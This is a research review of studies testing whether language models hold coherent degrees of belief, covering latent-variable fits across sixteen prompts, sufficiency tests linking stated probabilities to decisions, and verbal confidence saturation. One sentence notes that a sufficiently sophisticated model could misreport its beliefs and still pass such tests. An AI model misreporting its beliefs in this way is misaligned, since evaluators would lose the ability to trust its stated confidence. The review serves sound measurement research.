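Each combination of language model and domain has its own fitted statistical model. The numerical probability anchors the latent variable $z$, and the other fifteen answers have logistic response curves. All the slopes must be positive, so a higher $z$ can only make the language model more likely to screen the patient, accept the bet or pick a higher label.

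Without restrictions like this, the claim that one number explains all the answers would be empty. The binary digits of $z$ could list the thirteen decisions, and strange enough curves could map $z$ to each one. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, argues more generally that predictability isn't enough for belief, because any behaviour fits some bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. We need a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions should be related, even if no real agent fully meets it. Requiring positive slopes is a weak standard of this kind, because the model's choices must move in the right direction but don't have to switch at the right point.

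About 64% of the cases were for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, or roughly 320, 80 and 100 cases if none are missing. The curves and the distribution of $z$ are fitted to the training cases, and the validation cases are used to decide when to stop, before the model overfits. For each test case, the curves stay fixed and Bayes' rule gives a distribution for $z$ based on some of the answers. Averaging the curves over this distribution predicts the remaining answers.

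In the main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted all thirteen decisions from the three reports (the number, the label and the range), and then all three reports from the thirteen decisions. This is harder than withholding one prompt at a time, because the 2-point and 9-point bets would nearly determine a missing 4-point bet even if bets were unrelated to stated probabilities.

### How well the answers predicted each other

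They used two measures of accuracy. One, the *concordance index*, measures how well the predictions rank cases. For screening decisions, it considers every pair of patients in which the model screened only one, and gives the share of pairs in which that patient had the higher predicted probability of being screened. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For reports, the pairs are cases with different answers.

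The other measure, $R^2$, is the proportional reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the average answer to that prompt. It also depends on the size of the predictions. Suppose a model screens half the patients, and we predict .55 for each patient it screens and .45 for each of the others. The concordance is a perfect 1, but $R^2$ is only .19 because the predictions are all close to the average of .5.

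For the most capable models, concordance was between about .80 and .95 and $R^2$ was between about 60% and 90%. Less capable models did much worse, and results broadly followed a general index of model capability. Smolin and Wilder also plotted the plain decision against the inferred $z$. The curves for weaker models were noisy and rose slowly, while those for stronger models were closer to a step, with the decision changing from "no" to "yes" at some value of $z$.

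These $R^2$ values are high for single sampled answers. If a decision goes each way half the time and the model picks the answer favoured by $z$ with probability .9, even knowing $z$ exactly would give an $R^2$ of only .64. With probability .97, the maximum would be .88.

However, both measures, like correlations, depend on how much the cases differ. Easy contrasts, such as between a healthy 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with diabetes, could produce a high concordance on their own. It would be useful to know the concordance among cases with similar stated probabilities, say between .10 and .20, because the overall figures don't show whether the prompts agree on such close cases.

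### Unseen framings and domains

So far, the observer has seen other examples of every prompt during training. Smolin and Wilder also tested predictions for a framing or domain that the training data left out. For this they used one curve for all the threshold, cost and betting prompts:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\left[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\right]$$

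Here $\tau$ is the threshold implied by the instructions, such as .20 for the 4-point bet. If $\alpha$ is zero, the odds are even when $z$ equals $\tau$. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated from two framings and tested on the third, or estimated from two domains and tested on the third. The hardest test uses a framing and a domain that were both left out of the estimation.

The transfer test depends much more on the model being rational than the main test does. In the main test, each prompt has its own intercept, so a model that accepts bets only at unreasonably good odds can still be easy to predict. In the transfer test, the observer has never seen the model's answers to bets and has to assume that the model treats bets like the equivalent thresholds or costs.

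The strongest models did well on this test, with an area under the ROC curve (the concordance index for yes-or-no answers) close to 1 and an $R^2$ of roughly .6 to .8. Less capable models lost much more accuracy than they had lost in the original setting. For these results, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from other decisions. When they inferred it only from the three reports, the results were similar, except that $R^2$ was lower when Werewolf was the new domain.

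The transfer results are stronger evidence for a latent belief than the main results are, because we wouldn't expect unrelated habits to carry over. For example, knowing only that a model tends to screen older patients wouldn't let someone predict its bets on Werewolf.

### Adding a second dimension

To see whether one latent variable was enough, Smolin and Wilder repeated the analysis with two. The numerical probability still depended only on the first, while all the other answers could depend on both and could rise or fall with the second. They also tried a single latent variable with curves that could bend at seven fixed points but still had to rise. They tested both extensions on all 27 combinations of model and domain by predicting each answer from the other fifteen. The predictions were almost exactly as accurate as before.

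Predicting one answer at a time makes this a fair test for some kinds of second factor. For instance, if a language model were unusually reluctant to bet on certain patients, three of its bets would show that reluctance, and only the two-dimensional model could use it to predict the fourth. The second dimension did not improve the predictions, which suggests that any such factor was small.

This doesn't completely rule out a second factor. The distribution of the two variables alone has 49 adjustable values, and with around 320 training cases, error in estimating the extra parameters could cancel a small gain. One extra dimension also can't fully represent the separate peculiarities of thresholds, costs and bets. The evidence is about prediction, so it doesn't directly show whether the residuals of similar prompts are correlated.

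### How much a single stated probability reveals

If one latent variable lies behind all the answers, we may not need sixteen prompts to estimate it. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the numerical probability alone with predictions based on all the answers except the one they were predicting. They measured how much of the concordance above chance the single number retained:

$$\frac{\text{concordance from the number alone} - .5}{\text{concordance from all other answers} - .5}$$

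If the concordances were .88 and .92, for example, the number would retain .38/.42, or 90%. It retained over 90% for the best models and much less for weak models, whose answers were also harder to predict from all the other prompts together.

This is partly because a stated probability is more informative than a yes or no. A "yes" to the 20% threshold might come from a credence of .25 or .95, while a stated probability can distinguish the two. But it would still be useless for predicting decisions if it were unrelated to them. For capable models, the extra prompts seem more useful for checking whether there is a common factor than for estimating it.

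A high score doesn't mean we can take the stated probability at face value, because the fitted curves would compensate for a systematic bias in it.

### Where the decisions switch

Smolin and Wilder ask how to interpret a language model that gives an event a probability of 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. The two answers look contradictory because the bet is favourable at any probability above 33.3%. A one-factor model can easily accommodate them by giving the betting prompt a threshold above 60%. The same credence could then determine both answers, with the language model accepting the bet only when its credence exceeds that threshold.

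They estimated these switching points for each framing. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would switch at 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% under all three framings. Of the three models whose results they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to this, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The strongest model switched at nearly the same points under every framing, but weaker models' switching points varied, and they often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

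The comparison between framings is more robust than the comparison with the instructions. All the switching points are measured on the scale of the stated probabilities, so if a model overstated its probabilities, every switching point would look too high. This error would affect equivalent framings equally, so it could not explain a difference between the 20% threshold and the 4-point bet.

One possibility is a difference in preferences. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion could explain the higher thresholds for bets, and they don't take a position on whether framing effects are irrational. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences more directly, by estimating which costs would best explain a model's choices given its stated beliefs. It found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when the user has specified different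 ones, according to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A switching point in the wrong place could therefore mean that a model ignored the stated costs, so it isn't enough to show that the model's credence is wrong.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe even the less capable models as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily probabilities. This seems reasonable if "belief" means a quantity that shifts different answers in the same direction. That is a weak sense of the word, because a model could have such a belief and still accept or reject the same gamble depending on the wording.

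### How much depends on the reasoning

The inferred belief could belong to the model or only to one run of it. The models reason before answering and their text is sampled, so two runs can start from the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

Smolin and Wilder studied this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases per domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then asked for a numerical probability five times after each piece, giving 25 answers per case. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance within a case that comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the averages for the five pieces had a variance of .01, and the variance of the answers around those averages was also .01, the intraclass correlation would be .5.

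The actual values were typically around .5, so about half of the variation in answers to the same question about the same case followed the reasoning the model happened to have written. This figure excludes differences between cases, which could be much larger, so it doesn't mean that half of all the variation in stated probabilities came from reasoning.

In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and put all sixteen prompts after each one. Known answers usually predicted withheld answers better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. The gain was sometimes substantial, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value. Runs of the same model therefore tend to have similar beliefs, which shift as the model reasons.

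This implies that some of the apparent measurement noise in the main experiment is real variation in the model's belief. Each of the sixteen answers came with its own reasoning, so the prompts may have measured slightly different beliefs. The fitted $z$ is best understood as roughly the model's typical credence for the case, and its credence in a particular conversation could be well above or below that.

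### Do decisions contain information that the stated probability lacks?

An earlier test required fewer assumptions about how beliefs produce actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a medical condition. In a separate context, they asked the models to diagnose the condition in the same patient, rule it out or decline to decide.

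Their main requirement is *sufficiency*. If the stated probability is the belief that guides the decision, it should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the decision. Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should then not help predict who has the condition. If the patients whom the model diagnoses are ill more often than others with the same stated probability, the model must have used information that the stated probability does not reflect.

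The argument doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. Suppose the evidence affects an agent's probability of taking each action only through its belief. Then, for a given belief, the probability of each action is the same whether or not the patient is ill. This holds even if the agent makes random errors, avoids risk or dislikes giving a diagnosis, as long as its preferences don't depend on the evidence in some other way.

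Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Sufficiency failed in all sixteen combinations of task and model. To see how much this mattered, they predicted the patient's true condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5–6% for the others. In several combinations, the reduction was close to zero.

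A single belief could still explain the answers despite these failures, because a noisy report can cause them too. Suppose a model's credence is .2 for half the patients and .8 for the other half, that these credences match the true rates of illness, and that the model diagnoses everyone in the second group. If it sometimes writes "50%" for patients in both groups, then among patients with a stated probability of .5, 80% of those it diagnoses are ill, compared with 20% of the others. The decision therefore adds a lot of information about who is ill beyond the stated probability, even though it depends entirely on the credence. The models' reports were noisy, with a standard deviation of about .10 between repeated runs of the same prompt.

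This is a good reason to use a latent variable. Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with the $z$ inferred from all sixteen answers, which should contain less noise than a single report. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the event occurred. In the kidney domain, if the model chose to screen half the time, a 5% violation would mean that disease rates differed by less than four percentage points between screened and unscreened patients with the same $z$.

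But the size of the violation also depends on how often the model's decision varies at a given $z$. If the model screens 95% of the patients at some level, the same gap counts for only about a fifth as much. Strong models have step-like curves, so their decisions rarely vary at a given $z$, which alone would make their scores low. The low scores are compatible with sufficiency but are not a very demanding test of it.

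Yamin and colleagues' second condition was that a higher stated probability should shift choices toward actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Choices clearly moved in this direction at every step in nine of the sixteen combinations. Six more combinations were compatible with the condition, and Llama 4 Scout violated it in the fever task. The positive slopes in the sixteen-prompt study build this condition into the model.

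They also prove that if both conditions hold, the data look exactly as they would for some approximately rational agent that really held the stated beliefs. They point out that passing the test only means it has failed to refute the reported beliefs. A sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Beliefs that guide action can also violate the laws of probability. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. They then asked for the probability of each value of another patient characteristic, and the probability of the condition given each value. The average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each value is, should equal the first answer, but the models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical baseline. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on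 this one.

### What the sixteen prompts leave out

Twelve of the sixteen prompts are numerical variants of three framings. If a model follows instructions perfectly, its twelve answers only place its credence in one of five ranges: below 5%, 5% to 10%, 10% to 20%, 20% to 33.3%, or higher. Credences of 40% and 95% would lead to the same twelve answers. Only the plain decision could distinguish them, and it adds only one more switching point. The lack of resolution above 33.3% matters less for kidney disease, which 18% of the test patients had, than for Werewolf and the experiments, where the event was true in 48% and 40% of the test data.

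No prompt asked the models for the probability that a patient does *not* have kidney disease, or asked them to bet against it, so we can't tell whether the two probabilities would add up to 1. In all thirteen decisions, the answer that fits a high credence is also option A. If some cases made a model more inclined to pick the first option, its decisions would agree even without a shared belief behind them. The label and range prompts partly guard against this, because option A is the lowest answer there, so a preference for the first option would make these reports disagree with the decisions.

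The study also has no paraphrases, so it doesn't measure the kind of variation that Liu found between prompts with the same meaning. Yamin and colleagues ran a small test of this sort by adding an introduction that told the model they would score its probability by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers changed by about as much as they did between repeated runs. For Llama 4 Scout, the typical change was .22, compared with .10 between runs. Smolin and Wilder use only one wording for the numerical question, which sets the scale for everything else, so they can't separate a model's belief from its reaction to that wording.

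The design also leaves out token probabilities, so it has nothing that corresponds to T1 or T2. All sixteen answers are text that the model wrote after reasoning. The strong agreement among them is therefore compatible with the weak agreement that other researchers found between internal and stated confidence. Asking for reasoning in every prompt may also have made the answers agree more. If the model estimates the probability of kidney disease in its reasoning before each answer, it is in effect answering the numerical question sixteen times.

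The evidence about each case is the same in all sixteen prompts, and Smolin and Wilder don't compare their predictions with ones made directly from that evidence. In the kidney domain, a simple rule using age, blood pressure and diabetes might predict many of the decisions. A shared response to a few obvious cues would also look like a common factor, so it would help to know how much $z$ adds to such a rule.

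Finally, they kept only the cases in which all sixteen answers were in a readable format. For most models this removed less than 5% of the cases in any domain. But only 63% of the Werewolf cases and 80% of the experiments remained for Llama 3.1 70B, and 81% of the Werewolf cases remained for Gemma 3 4B. If failures were independent, a failure rate of just 3% per answer would remove over a third of the cases. If these two models failed more often on long or confusing cases, the remaining cases would be easier, and their results might be too favourable. This wouldn't affect the conclusions about the strongest models, which lost hardly any cases.

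### Related results from other experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated the sixteen-prompt experiment by early October 2026, but several studies compare stated beliefs with actions in other ways.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) inferred beliefs from the experiments that five models chose to run and compared them with the beliefs the models stated. Across 13,484 reasoning traces, the inferred and stated beliefs correlated at .76, with a rank correlation of .55. In 35% of the batches, however, the models never selected an option to which they had given the highest belief. The correlations also combine five models and six datasets, so differences between models or datasets could explain some of the agreement.

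Sun and colleagues, who cite Smolin and Wilder, used artificial problems in which the correct probability and the loss from each error are known, so they could separate losses caused by inaccurate stated beliefs from losses caused by actions that don't fit those beliefs. GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning made no errors on the simplest problems, but without reasoning it often chose actions that didn't fit its stated beliefs. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that probability implied only 87–90% of the time. How well a model's actions fit its stated beliefs can therefore depend on how much it reasons, and Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning in every prompt.

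*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) supports the results for weak models, although Wilder co-wrote both papers. The study covered six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and used eight equivalent framings of decisions in 20 domains. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Reasoning reduced that share to 5–8% for the three models that benefited most.

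The stated probabilities also moved when the prompt mentioned payoffs. After allowing for sampling noise, the typical shift was between .16 and .24 without reasoning, and it was often no smaller with reasoning. This is a problem for any model with one latent variable per case, because if the shift differs from case to case, the reports and the decisions no longer measure quite the same belief. The intercepts of the decision prompts could absorb the change if payoffs raised every credence by the same amount in log-odds.

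Training can change how closely a model's decisions follow its stated beliefs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained the small models to keep their original stated probability and choose the action it implied, which made them more coherent even in domains outside the training data. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved but the stated beliefs did not improve to match. A single factor that fits one version of a model might therefore fit the next version less well, even if the next version makes better decisions.

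## Why do some confidence formats hardly correlate?

The sixteen prompts agreed closely for strong models, but other researchers have found formats that barely agree at all. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. They used six sets of 500 questions, three on facts and three on mathematics, and had each model express confidence in its own answers in three formats:

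- **Format A:** a whole number from 0 to 100
- **Format B:** one of five labels, from "Certain" to "No idea"
- **Format C:** a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass scores 0

Before collecting the data, they registered the prediction that if stated confidence reflected a stable property of the model, every pair of formats would have a rank correlation of at least .60. All the correlations were well below .60.

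| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A and B | .126 |
| A and C | −.069 |
| B and C | .247 |

They conclude that one can't treat stated confidence as a stable scalar property of a model. The correlations are too low to use the three formats interchangeably. Whether the formats could still share a common factor depends on why the correlations are so low.

One clue is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering under Format C has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive if $p$ is above two-thirds. If a rating of 90 or higher were a model's actual estimate of $p$, the model should therefore never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they rated 90 or higher. A single factor could account for this if the models were too reluctant to answer, but then they should pass less often at higher ratings,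 and overall they passed slightly more often.

### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

Suppose two formats have true scores that correlate at $\rho$, and each format adds its own unrelated error. The errors increase each format's variance but not the covariance between them, so the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

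This is Spearman's *attenuation formula*. If two formats each have a reliability of .20, we can't expect them to correlate above .20, even if they measure the same thing ($\rho = 1$). Two formats that measure the same thing would need reliabilities of about .60 each to reach the required correlation of .60.

The meaning of the observed .247 correlation between Formats B and C therefore depends on how reliable the formats are. If both had reliabilities of .25, the correlation would be about as high as possible. If both had reliabilities of .80, their true scores would correlate only .31, so the formats would be measuring mostly different things. Ghosh and colleagues don't report the formats' reliabilities, so we can't tell which case is closer.

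Running each prompt twice would not settle this, since any quirks of the wording would be the same both times. It would be more useful to write two versions of each format. If two versions of the 0 to 100 question correlated only .20 with each other, a correlation of .20 with the labels would be unsurprising. If they correlated .80, something other than noise would have to explain the disagreement with the labels. (Part of the .80 could come from the shared format, so the corrected correlation would still need careful interpretation.)

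Attenuation also can't turn a positive correlation negative, because it multiplies $\rho$ by a positive number. A one-factor model can't produce the three correlations above, because the squared loading of Format A would have to be negative (.126 × (−.069) / .247 = −.035). The negative correlation is small, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −.111 to −.030, so sampling error probably doesn't explain it. Something else must have contributed, possibly the mixing of models and question sets.

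### What pooling does to a correlation

Ghosh and colleagues report one coefficient for each pair of formats across the whole study. This coefficient combines how much the formats agree within each model with how much the models differ from each other.

Suppose the numerical rating correlates .30 with willingness to answer within each of two language models. One model's ratings are 1.2 standard deviations higher on average, but it is 1.2 standard deviations less willing to answer. If we combine equal amounts of data from both, the correlation is −.04, even though a one-factor model might fit each language model's data separately.

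Pooling question sets can also create a high correlation, as mixing obvious truths with obvious falsehoods can. Calibration may add to this effect. If a model gets 10% of the questions right in one set and 70% in another, and we calibrate two confidence signals separately in each set, both will average about .10 in the hard set and .70 in the easy one.

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a signal read from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The pooled rank correlation was .086 before calibration and .83 after they calibrated each combination of model and question set separately. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

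So we can't tell from a pooled correlation, whether low or high, how many factors a single model needs. We can check by calculating the correlations separately for each model and question set.

### Ratings at the top of the scale

A format that gives nearly every answer the same rating can't correlate strongly with anything that varies. Suppose that 87.5% of answers get the same top rating, and that another measure ranks all the answers without ties. Even if the lower ratings go to exactly the answers that the other measure ranks lowest, the rank correlation can't exceed .57, just below the .60 that Ghosh and colleagues required. A ceiling can therefore lower a correlation considerably without any random error, though .57 isn't the exact limit for their data, because their ratings of 90 or higher weren't all identical and the other formats have ties too.

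The models were this confident even though only 28% of the answers were correct in a subset of 842 test questions for which all the confidence signals were available.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the same bunching in several model families. In this pre-registered study, seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and the share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models.

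Cacioli then applied a validity screen adapted from clinical personality tests, where such screens detect answers that are too uniform or erratic to interpret. The screen counts ratings of at least 50 as high confidence. It classifies a model's ratings as invalid if more than 95% fall on the same side of 50, if the model is highly confident in nearly all its wrong answers, or if low confidence is more common for right answers than for wrong ones. All seven models failed, and two never gave a rating below 50.

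Ratings that fail this screen can still contain information. A model that always wrote 60, 70 or 80 for wrong answers and 95 for right ones would separate them perfectly, but it would fail the screen because all its ratings are above 50. The seven models' ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly better than chance, with concordances between .527 and .683. Most of this separation came from the small share of answers rated below the ceiling.

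Cacioli also tried ten verbal labels, but we can't learn much from the result about whether labels work better than numbers. For five models, accuracy on the trivia questions fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%, from at least 59% with the numerical format. The other two often gave responses that the scoring program couldn't read. The instruction was to label "the answer above", although the model had not yet given an answer. Some models may have picked a label without answering the question. If so, the instruction caused the failure, and we can't infer how labels would work in a better prompt.

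The relation to log-probability is also hard to interpret. Cacioli tried to predict each model's numerical ratings from the average log-probability of the tokens in its answers, and the median $R^2$ on held-out data was only .06. The ratings hardly varied, so there was almost nothing to predict, and the low $R^2$ isn't good evidence that the two kinds of confidence are independent. The few lower ratings weren't random, since the average rating across the seven models correlated .50 with a measure of question difficulty.

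A ceiling can make a format look robust. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much confidence changes across ten slightly different wordings of the request to answer a question. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation across wordings. Stated confidence scored .99 on one set of questions and .98 on another, averaged over 11 models. But a model that writes "95%" every time would score 1. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured whether confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On this measure, stated confidence scored only .03 and .07. The small spread across wordings is therefore not evidence that the ratings would correlate.

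### Is the information missing, or only the variation in the ratings?

A ceiling could arise because the model is almost equally confident in every answer, or because its confidence varies between answers but it fails to express the difference.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) provides some evidence for the latter in Gemma 3 4B. The ceiling rate was 97.7%, and the ratings separated right from wrong answers with a concordance of only .554. The spread of the model's token probabilities at the start of the answer reached .701. Simple classifiers trained on its hidden states reached between .619 and .837, depending on where they read the states.

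Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how often ten sampled answers were correct. The pre-registered version failed, with concordance falling to .509, because nearly all the training examples had high confidence. In an exploratory version that included questions the model usually got wrong, concordance rose to .774. The model had learned to write almost only "5%" or "95%", and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed its answers as well as its stated confidence.

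Given these results, a lack of relevant information probably doesn't explain why the model's original ratings were uniform. But a classifier trained on correct answers can find patterns that the model itself doesn't use as a degree of belief, so we can't tell from the better concordance whether the original model had varied credences it failed to report.

### Does stated confidence track correctness or commitment?

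Even when ratings vary, they may reflect something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model answered a question, then rated its confidence in that answer under a separate prompt. Later, it was given the question and its answer in another prompt and had to choose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The model had not been told about this decision when it rated its confidence.

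Four of the models answered without reasoning, and Kumaran collected ratings from them on both a scale of ten labels and a scale from 0 to 100. These are the rank correlations between the two scales, calculated separately for each model and question set:

| Model | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Harder science and mathematics questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .38 | .03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .51 | .09 |
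| GPT-4o | .51 | .39 |
| Qwen3 235B | .36 | .46 |

Pooling can't explain these correlations, and neither can differences between answers, because the model rated the same answer each time. Most are much higher than the correlation of .126 between numbers and labels in the smaller models, but none reaches .60. A ceiling effect explains one of the lowest, the correlation of .10 between Gemma 4's ratings and log-probability. Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 to 292 of 296 answers on the harder questions. With so few exceptions, its ratings could not have had a rank correlation above about .20 with any measure that has no ties.

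Kumaran then compared how well each confidence measure predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model later committed to it. Across all tests of stated confidence, including those on four reasoning models, concordance averaged .16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For confidence based on log-probability, the average difference was close to zero.

A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of the chance of being right. A model with a credence of .7 in each of ten answers might commit to all of them, but we would expect three to be wrong. For the four models that didn't reason, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the label ratings that log-probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median concordance .64) but not correctness (median .49).

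Kumaran takes this as evidence that stated confidence contains a separate tendency to stand behind an answer. The commitment result alone wouldn't require a separate factor. If ratings, log-probability and decisions all loaded .6 on one factor, the part of the ratings that log-probability doesn't predict would still correlate .25 with the decisions, because log-probability is a noisy measure of the factor. But if the same factor also determined the chance of being right, that part of the ratings should also predict correctness, and it didn't.

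Ratings and decisions appear to share something that doesn't make answers more accurate. It might be a disposition to commit, or it might be mistaken belief, since a model convinced of a false answer will rate that answer highly and commit to it. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. The finding is a good reason not to use stated confidence as a measure of accuracy, but a weaker reason not to use it as a measure of credence, because a credence can be wrong and still guide decisions.

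Whether a model answers or abstains also depends on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the factual questions when the prompt urged caution, and on 35% when it didn't. Stated confidence still predicted commitment better than correctness under the neutral wording, so the change in wording seems mostly to shift the intercept.

### Why did the sixteen prompts agree so much better?

Smolin and Wilder reported concordances of about .80 to .95 for their most capable models. If answers were normally distributed, the rank correlations of .126 and .247 would correspond to concordances of about .54 and .58. This conversion is rough because many of the answers are yes-or-no choices, but the gap is large. Three differences between the studies could help explain it.

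Model capability is the best-supported explanation. Smolin and Wilder used the same cases and prompts for every model, and stronger models were still much more predictable. Kumaran's larger models also had higher correlations than the small Qwen models in most cases. But size alone isn't enough, because Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of only .03 between labels and numbers on the harder questions. Xia and colleagues found that their measures of confidence improved only mildly with size, and often inconsistently across methods and models.

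Reasoning may also help, since Smolin and Wilder asked for it in every prompt. Kumaran's reasoning models rated their confidence only with labels, so no correlation with numerical ratings can be calculated for them. One of Cacioli's seven models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, reasoned before answering. It gave lower ratings after longer reasoning, with a correlation of −.41, but it still failed the validity screen, so reasoning was not enough to make that model's ratings usable.

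The studies also differ in what they asked the model to judge. Smolin and Wilder asked about external events, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, whereas the other studies asked how likely the model's own answer was to be correct. For a yes-or-no question, the two are mathematically related, but very different event probabilities can correspond to the same confidence in the answer. A model that gives the disease a probability of .05 should answer "no" with a confidence of .95, and a model that gives it a probability of .95 should answer "yes" with the same confidence.

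Converting each format's probability for an event into confidence in the answer it favours can substantially lower the correlation between formats. Suppose two formats give log-odds that are normally distributed around zero and correlate .60. After the conversion, the correlation drops to .33, even though the model and the amount of noise are unchanged. This happens because the new correlation measures only whether the formats agree on the strength of confidence, and no longer whether they agree that the event is likely or unlikely.

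Most of the questions in the other studies weren't yes-or-no questions, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But asking about a model's own answer still narrows the range of confidence, because the model has already chosen an answer it favours. It can also change which claim the model rates. In Cacioli's comparison of numbers and labels, the model had to answer the question again under each format. If it answers "Canberra" under one prompt and "Sydney" under the other, the two ratings needn't agree.

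We can't separate these explanations by comparing the published studies, because capability, reasoning and target change together. Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, and so did Smolin and Wilder, but even this model answered questions about its own answers without reasoning in one study and questions about external events with reasoning in the other. A direct test would ask one model the same yes-or-no questions, with and without reasoning, and collect both the probability of the event and confidence in a fixed answer each time. Using two wordings of every format would also show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to low reliability.

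## What do a prompt's loading, intercept and residual reveal?

The parameters of a fitted model describe how each template behaves, so they can show why templates disagree. The rows below are invented examples. Each gives the predicted probability of "yes" for propositions with factor values of −1, 0 and 1.

| Template | Line (log-odds) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.5 × factor | .18 | .50 | .82 |
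| Higher intercept | 0.8 + 1.5 × factor | .33 | .69 | .91 |
| Lower loading | 0.6 × factor | .35 | .50 | .65 |
| Reversed question | −1.5 × factor | .82 | .50 | .18 |

### Intercepts and the tendency to say yes

The template with the higher intercept gives more "yes" answers at every level of the factor, but a positive intercept doesn't by itself show a lean toward "yes". The factor has a mean of 0 by convention, so the intercept is the template's average log-odds of "yes" for this set of propositions. If the language model assigns most of them a high probability, even an unbiased template will have a positive intercept. We can therefore learn about the templates only from the difference between their intercepts.

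A reversed question can separate the lean from the propositions. Suppose the average log-odds of "yes" is 1.2 for "Is it true that...?" and −0.4 for "Is it false that...?". If both questions have the same lean, the lean is half the sum of these numbers, or 0.4, and the average for the propositions is 0.8.

A model's lean toward "yes" or "no" can be large, and its direction depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises about what is probable or possible. On questions without negation, Qwen3 0.6B was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 3.0% of the time when it was "no". For Gemma 4 E2B, the figures were 45.0% and 99.3%. Not every model leans, as Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time in both cases. Hasan and colleagues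 switched off reasoning wherever they could, and the leans might be smaller with it on.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that five models leaned toward "no" on English questions about legal texts, whether the prompt asked if they agreed or if they disagreed. The published counts don't really support this, and suggest instead that most of the models leaned toward "yes". The paper compares the number of "no" answers under both wordings with how often the model rejected a given option in a neutral question. But a consistent model would say "no" to "Do you disagree...?" when it had *accepted* that option. Adding up the "yes" answers to the agreement and disagreement questions avoids the need for the neutral question. For each case, a consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two, so the total should equal the number of cases, 3,394. It was 20–30% higher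 for four of the models and 2% lower for GPT-4o.

### Negative loadings

A reversed question should have a negative loading, because a higher credence makes "yes" less likely. If a question that isn't reversed has a clearly negative loading, the cause is probably a mistake elsewhere, such as a scoring program that reads option A as "yes" when that option means "no".

A *positive* loading on a reversed question is also a warning. Hasan and colleagues negated the same questions in two ways that left the correct answers the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% when the prompt asked "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" to 17.5% when it asked "Is it not correct that...?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that...?".

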